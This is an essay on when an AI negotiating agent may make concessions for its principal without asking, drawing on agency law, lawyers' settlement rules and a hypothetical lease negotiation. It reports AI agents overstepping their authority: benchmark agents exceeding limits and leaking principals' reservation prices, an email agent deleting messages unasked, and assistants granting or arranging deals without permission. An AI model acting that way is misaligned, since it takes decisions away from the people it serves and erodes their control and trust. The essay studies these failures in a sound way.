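# When an AI agent may concede its principal's priorities without asking

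## Conceding on someone else's behalf

In law and economics, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal, who may be a person or an organization. A lawyer who settles a client's claim is an agent, and so, at least in the everyday use of the word, is an AI system that haggles over its user's phone bill. The standard American definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law. It requires both sides to consent that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and stay subject to the principal's control. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) applies this definition to AI. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) uses "principal" in much the same way, for a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources an assistant is supposed to represent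 or act on.

Bargaining strains this arrangement because the counterparty (the other side of the deal) wants something different, and the agent can seldom get an agreement without giving something up. A concession means accepting worse terms on something the principal values in order to reach or improve a deal. Some concessions are so small that the principal would be annoyed to hear about them, but others give away what the principal cared about most, so the agent needs a way to tell which ones it may make alone.

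AI agents already bargain for firms and, in trials, for individuals. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them for supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office marketplace, agents running on the company's Claude models closed 186 deals for 69 employees without checking in, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic is still weighing how often such an agent should check in, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report that rests on unnamed sources. The company has reportedly asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair, and has explored having users supply a signed document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

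### Dana's lease

Suppose Dana wants to rent an apartment, and her AI agent is negotiating a 12-month lease with the landlord. She has told the agent that it may agree on its own to any rent up to $1,800 a month, must ask her before agreeing to more, and may never go above $1,950. She has also said that keeping her dog matters to her, but not how much.

The agent may accept a rent of up to $1,800, the auto-accept threshold, without asking. The hard limit is $1,950, the worst terms Dana would accept, which economists call her reservation value. The rents in between form the ask-first band. Together with the remark about the dog, these make up the agent's mandate, which is the principal's instructions and limits for the negotiation as they stand when the agent acts.

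The last part of that definition matters because people change their minds during a negotiation. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, ran AI agents through simulated negotiations, and in 30% of the situations the simulated principal tightened the hard limit at the third turn. Of the agreements the agents reached after such a change, 13% met only the old limit.

Now the landlord makes an offer: $1,750 a month, if the dog goes.

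The rent of $1,750 is $50 below the point where Dana wanted to hear from her agent, so an agent that checks only the rent would accept it without asking her. But her hard limit is $1,950. If the landlord would allow a dog for more money, she could pay up to $200 a month more to keep it, or $2,400 over the year. She may think that a bargain or absurd. An agent that signs at $1,750 without asking has in effect decided for her that keeping the dog isn't worth the extra rent.

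### Permission, binding effect and the duty to ask

Suppose the agent signs the lease and Dana finds out that evening. Her complaint could raise any of three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the agent had permission to agree, whether the lease binds her, and whether the agent should have asked her first.

Whether the agent had permission to concede depends on what Dana told it, which can reasonably be read in two ways. On one reading, she let it agree to any rent up to $1,800 and set no condition about the dog. On the other, her remark about the dog was also an instruction, and the agent's discretion covered only the rent.

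Whether the lease binds Dana also involves the landlord. If the agent had permission, the lease normally binds her, because the agent had what lawyers call actual authority, a power to bind the principal that rests on what the principal has communicated to the agent. If the agent had no permission, the lease may still bind her, depending on what she led the landlord to believe. If the landlord dealt with the agent for a week with Dana's knowledge, and had no hint that she would mind losing the dog, he has at least an arguable claim to his lease.

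Whether the agent should have asked Dana first is a question about how well it did its job, and it seems fairly clear that it should have. Dana had mentioned the dog, and the agent did not know what she would pay to keep it. Messaging her would have taken little effort, and she will have to live with the result for twelve months. Signing without asking her could have been a serious mistake even if the agent had permission and the lease binds her.

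A different offer changes the answers. At $1,900 with the dog, the agent clearly may not sign without asking, because that rent is in the ask-first band. If the agent has told the landlord that anything above $1,800 needs Dana's approval, the landlord can hardly claim he relied on the agent's signature. If he has never heard of a threshold, he may be able to hold Dana to the lease. Either way, the agent should have asked, even if Dana turns out to be delighted. At $1,780 with the dog, the agent may sign, the lease binds Dana, and asking for her approval would waste her time.

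In a similar recent dispute in North Carolina, the roles were reversed and the AI acted for the landlord. Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, owed $3,934.17 in rent. On November 8, 2026, she received an email, signed by her apartment complex, asking what payment date would suit her. She proposed November 30 and got a reply the same day that this would work. Sukheja, in *Woman evicted from North Carolina home*, reports that an eviction notice followed on November 16, and that the leasing office then told Mack that its AI assistant, Olivia, had sent the emails and had granted the extension by mistake.

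The leasing office reportedly said that Olivia had no permission to grant the extension. Mack says the complex should honor it anyway. *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the complex told residents in December 2025 that its new AI agent could handle their questions about rent and maintenance, which gives her position some support. But a spokesman for the complex says a local court had already ruled in its favor on October 23, about two weeks before the emails, so the outcome may depend on that ruling and hardly at all on Olivia's authority. UKNIP's *Tenant says AI chatbot approved late rent before eviction* adds that the complex has not publicly accepted Mack's account and that the legal effect of the messages remains open.

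### Bad bargains and unauthorized ones

Dana's agent can fail her by making a poor bargain within its authority, or by making any bargain, good or poor, that exceeds its authority. The first failure calls for a better negotiator, and the second calls for better limits or better obedience. Readers can't detect either failure from a record that shows only whether a deal closed.

Liu's benchmark is useful here because it keeps them apart. It consists of 1,764 scripted negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and deposits. Each agent gets an auto-accept threshold, a hard limit and a private channel for asking its principal. Liu counts a loyalty breach when the agent agrees to terms beyond the hard limit. An authority breach is an agreement in the ask-first band without prior approval, or the release of a protected document without approval. The quality of the bargain gets its own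 measure, normalized surplus, which for a tenant comes to

surplus = (hard limit − agreed rent) ÷ (hard limit − lowest rent the agent could have got)

A deal at the hard limit scores 0 and the best obtainable deal scores 1. Suppose Dana's landlord would have accepted $1,650 with the dog. An agent that settles for $1,800 with the dog scores 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. It has stayed within its authority but missed half of the available gain. Suppose instead that the landlord would never go below $1,900. An agent that signs at $1,900 without asking scores 50 ÷ 50, or 1, but has committed an authority breach.

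In Liu's tests of 17 models, authority breaches occurred in 2% to 23% of episodes and loyalty breaches in 1% to 26%. With all models pooled, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty. That figure overstates how often models exceeded their authority, because it also counts breaches of confidentiality, and many of the models told the counterparty their principal's limit. Of the agreements with a breach, 29% still left the principal better off than the hard limit. Liu tested only open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) of up to 120 billion parameters, with their reasoning switched off or set low, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems now in use.

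The dog offer scores rather well on these measures. At $1,750 it involves no loyalty or authority breach, and if $1,650 was obtainable, the surplus is 200 ÷ 300, or about 0.67. That is higher than the surplus for the $1,800 lease with the dog. Because the scheme places all its limits on one number, it can't account for a loss that Dana never expressed numerically.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case outside negotiation in which an agent oversteps without doing any apparent harm. A user named Emily asks her agent to suggest emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of messages itself. Emily checks and finds that nothing important is gone. Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure because it weakens her control over the agent and her trust in it. The same seems true of an unauthorized deal that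 turns out well for Dana. She set the threshold at $1,800 because she wanted to make the decision herself above that point, and an agent that decides for her takes that away even if it decides well.

Such overreach is common, at least in tests. Zhang and colleagues ran four models on 286 tasks in varying set-ups, and the agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was similar for actions that did direct harm (17.9%) and actions that did not (20.8%), which suggests that training a model to avoid harmful outcomes does not by itself teach it to stay within its instructions.

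### Why a blanket rule fails

If the agent had to ask about every concession, none would surprise Dana, but she would be doing the negotiating herself, with the agent carrying messages. A firm would lose more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a company bargain with suppliers it could not economically negotiate with one by one. If a manager has to approve each step, the company loses that advantage. In the competition MIT Sloan describes, the winning agent took part in nearly 400 negotiations.

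Caution can also prevent deals. When Liu gave one model a set of prompts meant to make it more loyal, breaches fell, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement dropped from 59% to 26%, and the share Liu counted as faithful successes fell by 7 percentage points. This result comes from one model and one set of prompts, and the prompts did not tell the model to ask about everything, so it is only indirect evidence against "always ask".

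Under the opposite rule, the agent never asks, so Dana can only set a single maximum rent in advance. If she sets it at $1,800, the agent will turn down a lease at $1,850 that she might gladly have taken, but if she sets it at $1,950, she gives up any say over the rents she wanted to think about. Whatever maximum she picks, the agent still has to guess about everything else.

An agent may guess its principal's priorities badly. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded books for them. Tested on ten books, the agents' rankings agreed with their own person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic fairly calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but the agents still got nearly four in ten pairs wrong. The company also found that the market fell short mostly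 because the agents knew too little about their participants, and less because of how they traded. A broad permission given in advance does not supply that missing knowledge. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Meta's Muse assistant used a Toronto seller's standing message setting to arrange a pickup without his knowledge.

Asking seems to help. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the principal before finishing a task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But the agents chose whether to ask, so the difference may have arisen because more careful agents asked more. In Liu's benchmark, a simple rule-based program that asked before accepting anything in the ask-first band, and kept its principal's secrets, succeeded in 92% of scenarios, compared with 75% for the best AI model.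 The principal in that benchmark answered at once, and asking used only one turn of the negotiation, whereas Dana may be asleep and the landlord may choose another applicant while the agent waits.

An ask-first band is a compromise between the two rules that works tolerably well for the rent but does not help with the dog. Dana could have set a second limit ("no lease without the dog unless you ask me"), and a signed document of the kind Anthropic has reportedly explored might have prompted her to write one. But the landlord could then ask for something else she had not thought of, such as her parking space. However carefully she drafts the mandate, her agent will at some point have to interpret her instructions on a matter they do not clearly cover.

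## Actual authority and unclear instructions

Human agents have always had to interpret instructions that do not quite fit the offer they receive, and the legal definition of authority allows for this. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, it "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the principal wishes it to act that way. A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that expresses her wishes. Under section 8.09, the agent must also stay within its actual authority and comply with the principal's lawful instructions.

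The test is a useful standard for what a system acting for Dana may do, whether or not a computer program can be an agent in the legal sense. That is a separate dispute, and Kleinberger (2011) states flatly in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* that a program cannot be one.

### Express and implied authority

Express authority covers what the principal has explicitly directed. Implied authority covers other acts that are, in the wording of section 2.02, "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a law-school text, gives the example of an agent who has agreed to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, but may not sell a house.

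In a harder example from the same text, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, so Adam may sign a purchase agreement. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from junior high, who has slipped in a clause sending any claim over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because nobody would think a request to buy books covers giving up a trial over something unrelated. In a real case with similar facts, Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina (2018), an attorney hired for tax and estate planning had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney lacked authority to do so.

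In Dye v. Tamko Building Products, a case noted in the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the court held that authority to buy shingles included authority to accept the maker's terms of sale. Homeowners had hired roofers, who ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on the wrapping. The terms bound the homeowners, even though they probably never saw the wrapping.

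### How the test works

To apply section 2.01 to a deal, one starts with what the principal had communicated to the agent by the time it agreed. Thoughts that she kept to herself do not count. Kleinberger illustrates this with Henry II of England, who exclaimed in frustration that nobody would rid him of the Archbishop of Canterbury. Four barons overheard him and killed the archbishop. In Kleinberger's view they acted as the king's agents even if he never meant it, because they could reasonably take his words that way. (One may doubt that the barons' reading was so reasonable, but the principle is standard.)

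The agent's belief must also rest on those communications. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who gets the boss a $5 coffee because of a magazine article and asks the seller to bill the boss. The assistant probably lacks actual authority, because the idea came from the magazine. An AI model could easily make the same mistake, since its training data contain a lot about what tenants generally want. That background can help it understand Dana's words, but it can't replace them. Perhaps most renters would give up a pet for a cheap enough apartment, but Dana has not said that she would.

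Under section 2.02, if Dana's agent knows what she meant by an instruction, it may act on that meaning, however badly she worded it. If it doesn't know, it must interpret the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the circumstances it has notice of and its fiduciary duty to act loyally for her benefit. So an agent that could close the deal today by reading an instruction loosely has to ask how someone loyal to Dana would read it.

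The agent must also actually hold the belief. If it suspects that Dana would object and signs anyway, it lacks authority, even if a more trusting agent could have signed in good conscience. Authority is judged at the moment of agreement. In Kleinberger's example, a contract was formed last Friday at 3 p.m., and the question is whether the agent had the power to make it then. If Dana is pleased with the deal on Saturday, she may choose to adopt it, but her pleasure does not show that the agent had authority on Friday.

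### The dog

Dana never said how much the dog matters, so when the landlord offers $1,750 without the dog, the agent doesn't know what she meant by her remark and has to interpret it as a reasonable person would.

One can reasonably argue that only her rent limits bind the agent, so it may sign. People tell rental agents about many preferences, such as light or a short commute, without meaning each one as a veto. The shingles case also seems to support this argument, because a no-pets clause is an ordinary lease term, and an agent with authority to agree to a lease can usually accept the terms that come with it.

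The agent probably lacks actual authority to take the offer, though a court could disagree. Nothing suggests that the homeowners had told their roofers to watch for any particular term, whereas Dana had mentioned the dog. It is hard to see why she would tell a negotiating agent about the dog except to influence what it agreed to. If the agent could accept a lease that excludes the dog without finding out what a lease that allows it would cost, her remark would have had no effect. The $1,800 threshold was presumably her figure for a home where she and the dog could both live.

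*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to spend up to $100 on sending a document and to make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. UPS would cost $95. The postal service would cost $75 but has been unreliable lately. An agent that picks UPS would likely be acting reasonably, because it stayed under the limit and served the principal's purpose. In the same way, Dana's agent may choose $1,780 with the dog over $1,750 without it. An agent that spent $150 on the document would have exceeded its authority and would owe the principal the extra $50.

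Riedl and Desai compare implied authority to a familiar problem in AI, where a designer can't list every behavior a system should avoid and so gives it an incomplete objective. The comparison is apt, but they note that a human agent who oversteps, unlike software, can face financial or even criminal penalties. The risk of those penalties is part of the reason a human's discretion is tolerable.

### Instructions that go out of date

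Actual authority can end in the middle of a negotiation. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, Dana can revoke it by telling the agent, even if she had promised not to, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Suppose she writes at noon that the agent may now sign alone only up to $1,700. The agent would have had authority to agree to $1,780 with the dog included at 11:55, but not at 12:05 if her message had reached it by then. Under this test, the agents in Liu's benchmark had no actual authority to make deals that met only a superseded limit.

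Notice is awkward to apply to software. Dana's message may sit in an app that the agent checks only between rounds of bargaining, or it may have arrived so early in a long exchange that it is no longer in the model's context. A court would be unlikely to excuse a human agent who received a letter and forgot about it, and there seems no good reason to be more lenient with software. The simplest precaution is for the agent to reload the current mandate immediately before it agrees to anything.

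Authority can also end without the principal saying anything. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that she would no longer assent. If the agent can read Dana's email and sees that her employer has just laid her off, it should not sign a year's lease at $1,800 just because she approved that figure last week. An agent with broader access to her life will come across more such facts, which makes relying on an old instruction harder to defend.

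Section 3.09 only removes authority. Suppose the agent learns that Dana's sister has taken the dog for a few months. The case for accepting the no-dog lease is now stronger, but Dana may expect the dog back in the spring, so the agent still has to guess what she wants.

### When the agent must ask

The oldest leading case on unclear instructions, *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), favors the agent. A Liverpool buyer had ordered 500 tons of sugar from merchants in Mauritius, with some leeway on the quantity. The merchants could find only about 400 tons within his price limit and shipped that, but he refused it. The House of Lords held that he had to take the sugar because his letter could reasonably bear the meaning the merchants had given it. American courts took up the rule. In *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893), a dispute over a ship's charter, a New York court said that if the language is ambiguous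 and the agent in good faith adopts a "permissible construction", the principal cannot disown the result because he had meant something else.

The rule is fair because the principal chose the words and could have chosen clearer ones. But without limits, it would let an agent profit from any vagueness it noticed. The usual authority for a limit is the Court of Appeal's decision in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), where Lord Justice Robert Goff remarked that when an ambiguity is "patent on the face of the document", it may well be right for the agent to have the principal clarify the instruction before acting, "if time permits".

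Goff's "may well be right" falls short of a firm duty, but the remark gained weight when Lord Leggatt (2023) quoted it with approval in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, in a judgment that the other four Supreme Court justices joined. Leggatt reconciles the two cases by saying that an agent who acts on an honest and reasonable understanding of an instruction commits no breach, provided the agent acted reasonably in relying on that understanding. The agent's decision to go ahead without checking must therefore be reasonable, as well as its reading of the instruction.

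Even if the first argument about the dog shows that the agent's reading was reasonable, the agent still has difficulty meeting the second requirement. Dana's instructions clearly don't settle how to respond to the landlord's offer, and the agent could text her to ask.

Judges can disagree about when an agent should have noticed a problem. In a case from the 1920s that Leggatt recounts, Mr. Hilton sent his bank a telegram telling it not to pay a cheque he had written. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have asked whether he had made a mistake. The House of Lords did not question the bank's duty of care, but found no breach on the facts.

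A requirement for approval can itself be unclear. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), the agents' terms of appointment included a clause about the principals' approval. The High Court of Australia held that the document could reasonably mean that the agents were allowed to make provisional contracts, which would bind the principals unless they objected, and that a jury could treat the principals' silence as assent. Dana avoided that problem by telling her agent to ask *before* agreeing to more than $1,800. If she had written that anything above $1,800 was "subject to my approval", the agent could have argued that it was allowed to sign first and give her a day to object.

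Sometimes an instruction becomes ambiguous on its way to the person who acts on it. In one case, buyers had opened a credit to pay a seller in Batavia against a certificate from "experts". The cable to Batavia used a code word that could mean one expert or several. The seller committed fraud, the bank sued the buyers to recover its money, and the Court of Appeal (1926) ruled for the buyers. The nearest equivalent today may be an AI agent that condenses Dana's messages into a short note and later works from the note. If the note reads "dog: preferred", the agent can hardly defend itself by saying that "preferred" is vague, because Dana never used the word.

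Banks have tried to prevent unclear instructions. According to *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, an article in a maritime law journal, the standard rules for letters of credit required instructions to be "complete and precise". A credit issued under those rules still led to the lawsuit that the article discusses.

Asking also has limits, as *Philipp* illustrates. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to have £700,000 sent to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and she argued that Barclays should have held back if it had grounds to suspect fraud. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that when a customer has clearly authorized a payment, her bank must make it promptly and need not consider whether it is wise. A bank has much less discretion than a negotiator, so the case does not apply directly to Dana's agent, which would ideally warn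 her about an obvious swindle. But the case supports signing at once at $1,780 with the dog. If the agent delays to ask her again and another applicant takes the apartment, she has a fair complaint.

### Emergencies

English law lets an agent go beyond its instructions in a real emergency if it can't get new instructions in time and acts in good faith for the principal's benefit. This is called agency of necessity, and the typical case involves goods that will spoil.

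Springer v Great Western Railway (1921) shows how narrow the exception is. When a delayed shipment of tomatoes began to go bad, the railway company sold it without contacting the owner. Selling may have been sensible, but the company was liable because it could have asked the owner first.

The judge in *Drummond v Wood*, an old American case, was more lenient toward the agent. A ship's master could not sell a cargo of wine on the terms he had been given, so he left it with an established trading house, which advanced money against it. The judge thought the master had acted in good faith and within "the spirit and good sense of his instructions". The owners' instructions had become impossible to follow, which is different from a case where the agent could contact the owner but chooses not to.

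Dana's agent will seldom be able to plead necessity. Suppose the landlord offers the apartment at $1,900 with the dog allowed at 2 a.m., while Dana is asleep, and wants an answer by three. She may lose a good apartment, but nothing she owns is about to perish. Her instruction to ask first above $1,800 is also clear, so the agent may not sign, even if it is confident that she would say yes.

### An agent that reads the same words two ways

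Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a system may treat Dana's remark as a condition in one run and as a mild preference in the next. None of the cases above involved an agent like that, and it is unclear what it would mean for such a system to have a reasonable belief.

Much of the test still applies, because it concerns how a reasonable person would read the instruction, and that doesn't vary from run to run. If the careless reading is unreasonable, the agent lacks authority whenever it acts on that reading, even if most runs would have got it right. An instruction with two reasonable readings is harder. Arguably, a belief that changes without any new information is not really a response to Dana's words, and so cannot be reasonable. But two competent human agents might also have read her instruction differently, and *Ireland v Livingston* would have protected either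 of them.

The second view seems closer to the law, but it doesn't help the system much. If repeated runs produce different interpretations of an instruction, that is decent evidence that the instruction is ambiguous, and anyone who operates the system can easily find this out. Goff's remark then applies, and the agent should ask.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that on 30% of runs the agent decides that it may give up the dog without asking. If the landlord repeats his offer on five occasions and the agent considers it afresh each time, the chance that it accepts at least once is

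1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A human agent who turned the offer down on Monday would probably turn it down again on Friday, so the landlord would gain much less by repeating it. But suppose the AI agent reads the instruction five times before it responds to an offer, and signs without asking only if all five readings permit it. The chance that it mistakenly signs that offer falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Both figures assume, optimistically, that the readings are independent. If something in a model's training leads it to treat pets as unimportant, all five readings may share the error, and their agreement will make an unclear instruction look clear. If Dana has already explained what she meant about the dog, the agent should store her answer where every later run will find it, because under section 2.02 a meaning the agent knows takes priority over its own interpretation.

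### When an answer takes seconds

The merchants in *Ireland v Livingston* would have had to wait weeks for a reply from Liverpool, and the price of sugar would have changed in the meantime. By 1983, Goff could mention "the facilities of modern communications" as a further reason to ask. The older protection for a reasonable guess made most sense when guessing was the only practical way to get anything done. Dana carries a phone, and an agent that can reach its principal in seconds needs that protection far less.

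Still, the agent need not ask about everything. A careful enough reader can find an ambiguity in almost any sentence, and a language model can produce such doubts endlessly, but each question takes some of Dana's attention. Goff was referring to plain ambiguities. If the lease requires rent by the first of the month and Dana has never mentioned payment dates, the agent can reasonably treat that as one of the ordinary terms that come with an apartment. It can't treat a term affecting the dog the same way, because Dana did mention the dog.

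An agent that can message its principal in seconds may still have to wait for an answer. If the landlord makes his no-dog offer while Dana is on a flight, the agent should first ask him whether he will hold the apartment until she lands. If he refuses, it should probably let the offer go, since she can look for another apartment more easily than she can get out of a twelve-month lease.

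## A lawyer's authority to settle

Lawyers bargain for other people every day, and their profession probably has more detailed rules than any other about which concessions an agent may make without asking. Most of these rules concern settlement, in which the two sides end a legal dispute on agreed terms and give up the chance of a better result in court.

### The client decides

In the United States, the decision to settle belongs to the client. Under Rule 1.2(a) of the ABA model rules, which individual states adapt for their own lawyers, a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter" (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021).

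*Unsettling Questions Regarding Lawyer Civil Claim Settlement Authority* (Parness and Bartlett, 1999) describes what is now section 22 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers. Under that section, the client decides "whether and on what terms to settle a claim", so hiring a lawyer to run a case does not by itself allow the lawyer to settle it. The client may authorize the lawyer to make that decision, but she can revoke the permission, as with any agent. Where the law requires her personal approval, as it does for a guilty plea, she can't delegate the decision.

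A reserved decision stays with the principal, however broad the agent's general mandate. Dana could create one by telling her agent never to give up the dog without asking. If she wrote a week later, in exasperation, "just get me the apartment", the agent should still not give up the dog, because she has not specifically said that it may.

Lawyers disagree about how freely a client may hand over the decision to settle. vLex's *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer*, a guide to Connecticut practice, takes the stricter view that clients ordinarily may not delegate it. The South Carolina Bar's *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client* (2021) covers making offers as well as accepting them, since the client decides whether to "make or accept" an offer. The same rule seems right for Dana's agent. If it proposes $1,900 and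 the landlord accepts, she may have a lease at that rent, so an agent that must ask before accepting a rent should also ask before offering it.

### Offers the client has already answered

A client can decide only on offers she knows about, so Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to keep clients informed. The New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.4. Client Communications* reprints the American Bar Association's comment on the rule. Under that comment, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client its substance, unless the client has already indicated that the offer will be acceptable or unacceptable, or has authorized the lawyer to accept or reject it.

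This is the legal version of a pre-approved range, and Dana's rent limits fit it closely. If the landlord asks for $2,000, the agent can refuse without asking her. She hasn't yet said whether she would accept $1,900, so the agent must bring her that offer.

Some versions of the rule give the lawyer less discretion. Under the comment in the Kansas 12th Judicial District's *Rule 1.4*, a lawyer may withhold only an offer that the client has clearly said she will refuse, and should keep her informed even if she has delegated the decision. The text of Rule 1.4(c) published by the D.C. Bar contains no exception to the duty to report offers. The agent can still sign a lease Dana has already approved and then tell her at once. Asking her first would have some benefit, because she chose $1,800 before she knew how the talks would go and might want to push for less if the landlord offers $1,780 within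 five minutes, but that is a weak reason to delay the lease.

A price range also assumes that everyone knows what the price buys. Quimbee's *Turner v. Young*, a case summary, describes an insurance company's negotiator who went to a mediation with authority to pay up to $25,000. He then learned that the plaintiff would release her personal-injury claims but not some possible claims for invasion of privacy. Although he could have treated the $25,000 as still available, he telephoned the company, which authorized up to $20,000 for the narrower release. (The parties failed to agree anyway.)

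Dana's agent should treat the $1,750 offer the same way. Without the dog, the apartment is worth less to her, so her limit for it might be $1,500, or she might not want it at any rent. The comment that New Hampshire reprints supports asking her. Under it, a lawyer who has time should review all important provisions of a proposal with the client before agreeing.

### What an opponent may rely on in England

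English law has been more willing to hold clients to settlements they never approved. The leading case is Waugh v H B Clifford and Sons (1982), in which two house buyers sued a builder over defective work. The solicitors on both sides discussed a deal in which the builder would buy the houses back at a price set by a valuer. The builder told an employee at its solicitors' firm that it objected to one proposed valuer, but the message did not reach the solicitor negotiating the deal, who agreed to that valuer. The Court of Appeal held the builder to the deal.

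The decision depends on the difference between what the client has permitted and what the opponent may assume. *Compromise of Action by Counsel* (1989), a Malaya Law Review article, quotes an example from Lord Justice Brightman's judgment, in which a solicitor for the defendant in a defamation suit offers £100,000 to settle. The plaintiff may accept without asking for proof that the defendant agreed, even though the solicitor may have been grossly negligent in offering so much without checking. The solicitor has apparent authority, which rests on what the client has led the other side reasonably to believe. It does not cover matters "collateral to the suit", meaning those unrelated to the dispute.

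Brightman reasoned that lawyers reach many settlements while the client is somewhere else, and that the process would become slow and unpleasant if each side had to inspect the other's private correspondence. The Privy Council applied similar reasoning to the sale of two shops in *American Jewellery Company Limited v Commercial Corporation Jamaica Limited* (2013). The seller's lawyer had accepted deductions of about 1.4 million Jamaican dollars from the price, and the seller said it had known nothing about them. The judges held the seller to the deductions, partly because the same lawyer had already negotiated two changes to the contract without the seller objecting.

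A solicitor who settles against instructions is still liable to his own client. In Fray v Voules (1859), a client told her attorney not to settle and he settled anyway. The court held him liable to her even if the settlement was reasonable and for her benefit. Barristers, who argue cases in court, had much more freedom. According to *Compromise of Action by Counsel*, a client's instructions could not limit a barrister's power to settle. The client could only dismiss him, and had to do it openly enough for the other side to know. The article justifies this mainly by the barrister's duty to the court, which ranks above his duty to the client. An AI agent renting an apartment has no such duty, so the barrister cases don't justify overriding Dana.

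English and American law differ less than their rules suggest. Parness and Bartlett point to American cases in which a lawyer's apparent authority bound clients who had delegated no authority. The Indiana Supreme Court reconciled such results with Rule 1.2(a) by saying that the rule covers the relationship between lawyer and client, not their dealings with outsiders. English courts also have some power to undo a bad result. According to ICLR's headnote to *Marsden v Marsden* (1972), the court had discretion to set aside an order that a wife's barrister had agreed to against her instructions, even though the husband's barrister had not known about those instructions.

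### Signing subject to approval at home

Diplomats can reach an agreement without immediately binding their states. Under article 12 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a representative may sign "ad referendum", roughly "subject to referral", and the signature becomes a full one if the state confirms it. A representative may also sign subject to ratification, and the state then consents only when it ratifies. (In agency law, "ratification" instead means adopting an act that an agent had no authority to do.) Similarly, many unions let their negotiators reach a tentative contract, which the members then vote on.

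Treaty law also protects the principal more than Waugh does. Under articles 7 and 8, a negotiator normally needs a document called full powers, though presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers do not. If someone without authority acts for a state, the act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Brightman thought it officious for one solicitor to demand proof of another's authority, but states routinely demand it of each other's negotiators. If an AI agent could show a landlord a signed statement of the limits of its authority in a second or two, Brightman's argument from convenience would be much weaker.

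Dana's agent could use the same method for the terms of $1,900 with the dog. It would tell the landlord that the terms look acceptable and that the lease depends on Dana's confirmation by noon tomorrow. Dana keeps the decision, and both sides have a text to decide on. But the landlord is probably not bound either, and may rent to someone else before noon. Under article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must meanwhile avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The landlord has no comparable duty unless he agrees to one, so the agent should ask him to hold the apartment until noon.

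A more serious objection to consulting a principal who has not followed the talks is that a court may penalize it, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri did in *Nick v. Morgan's Foods, Inc.* (2000). The court had ordered mediation in a sexual harassment suit and required each side to send someone with authority to settle. Morgan's Foods sent a regional manager who could agree to no more than $500, while its general counsel stayed available by telephone. The company rejected two offers without making a counteroffer, and the judge ordered it to pay the mediation fees and the plaintiff's costs.

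He explained that the telephone was not good enough because the absent decision-maker hears only what the lawyer chooses to pass on, has minutes to absorb it, and is probably busy with something else, so the easiest response is to say no. Dana would be in much the same position if her agent texted "$1,900 with the dog, yes or no?" while she was in a meeting.

The judge's description of a bad consultation applies to Dana's case, but the penalty does not, because Morgan's Foods had disobeyed a court order and Dana owes the landlord no duty to send a fully authorized negotiator. An agent can reduce the problem by sending Dana the history of the offers with its question, though she may not read it. It would do better to ask what the dog is worth to her before it first writes to the landlord, when she has time to think.

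### Why the client keeps the decision

One reason for reserving settlement for the client is that the client's values may differ from the lawyer's. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with an extreme case in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Robert McCoy, on trial for three murders, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought that admitting the killings was the best way to avoid a death sentence, and told the jury that McCoy had committed them. The Court ordered a new trial without requiring McCoy to show that the admission had hurt his chances. It reasoned that a defendant might prefer to risk death rather than admit to killing his family, and that this choice belongs to him because it concerns the goal of the defense.

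*McCoy* concerns a constitutional right in criminal trials, but its reasoning also applies to the decision about Dana's dog. An agent might predict very well what the landlord will accept without knowing whether Dana would pay $200 a month to keep her pet. A stronger model might guess better, but that would be of limited help. McCoy's lawyer may well have been right about the odds, and he still had no authority to concede guilt over his client's objection.

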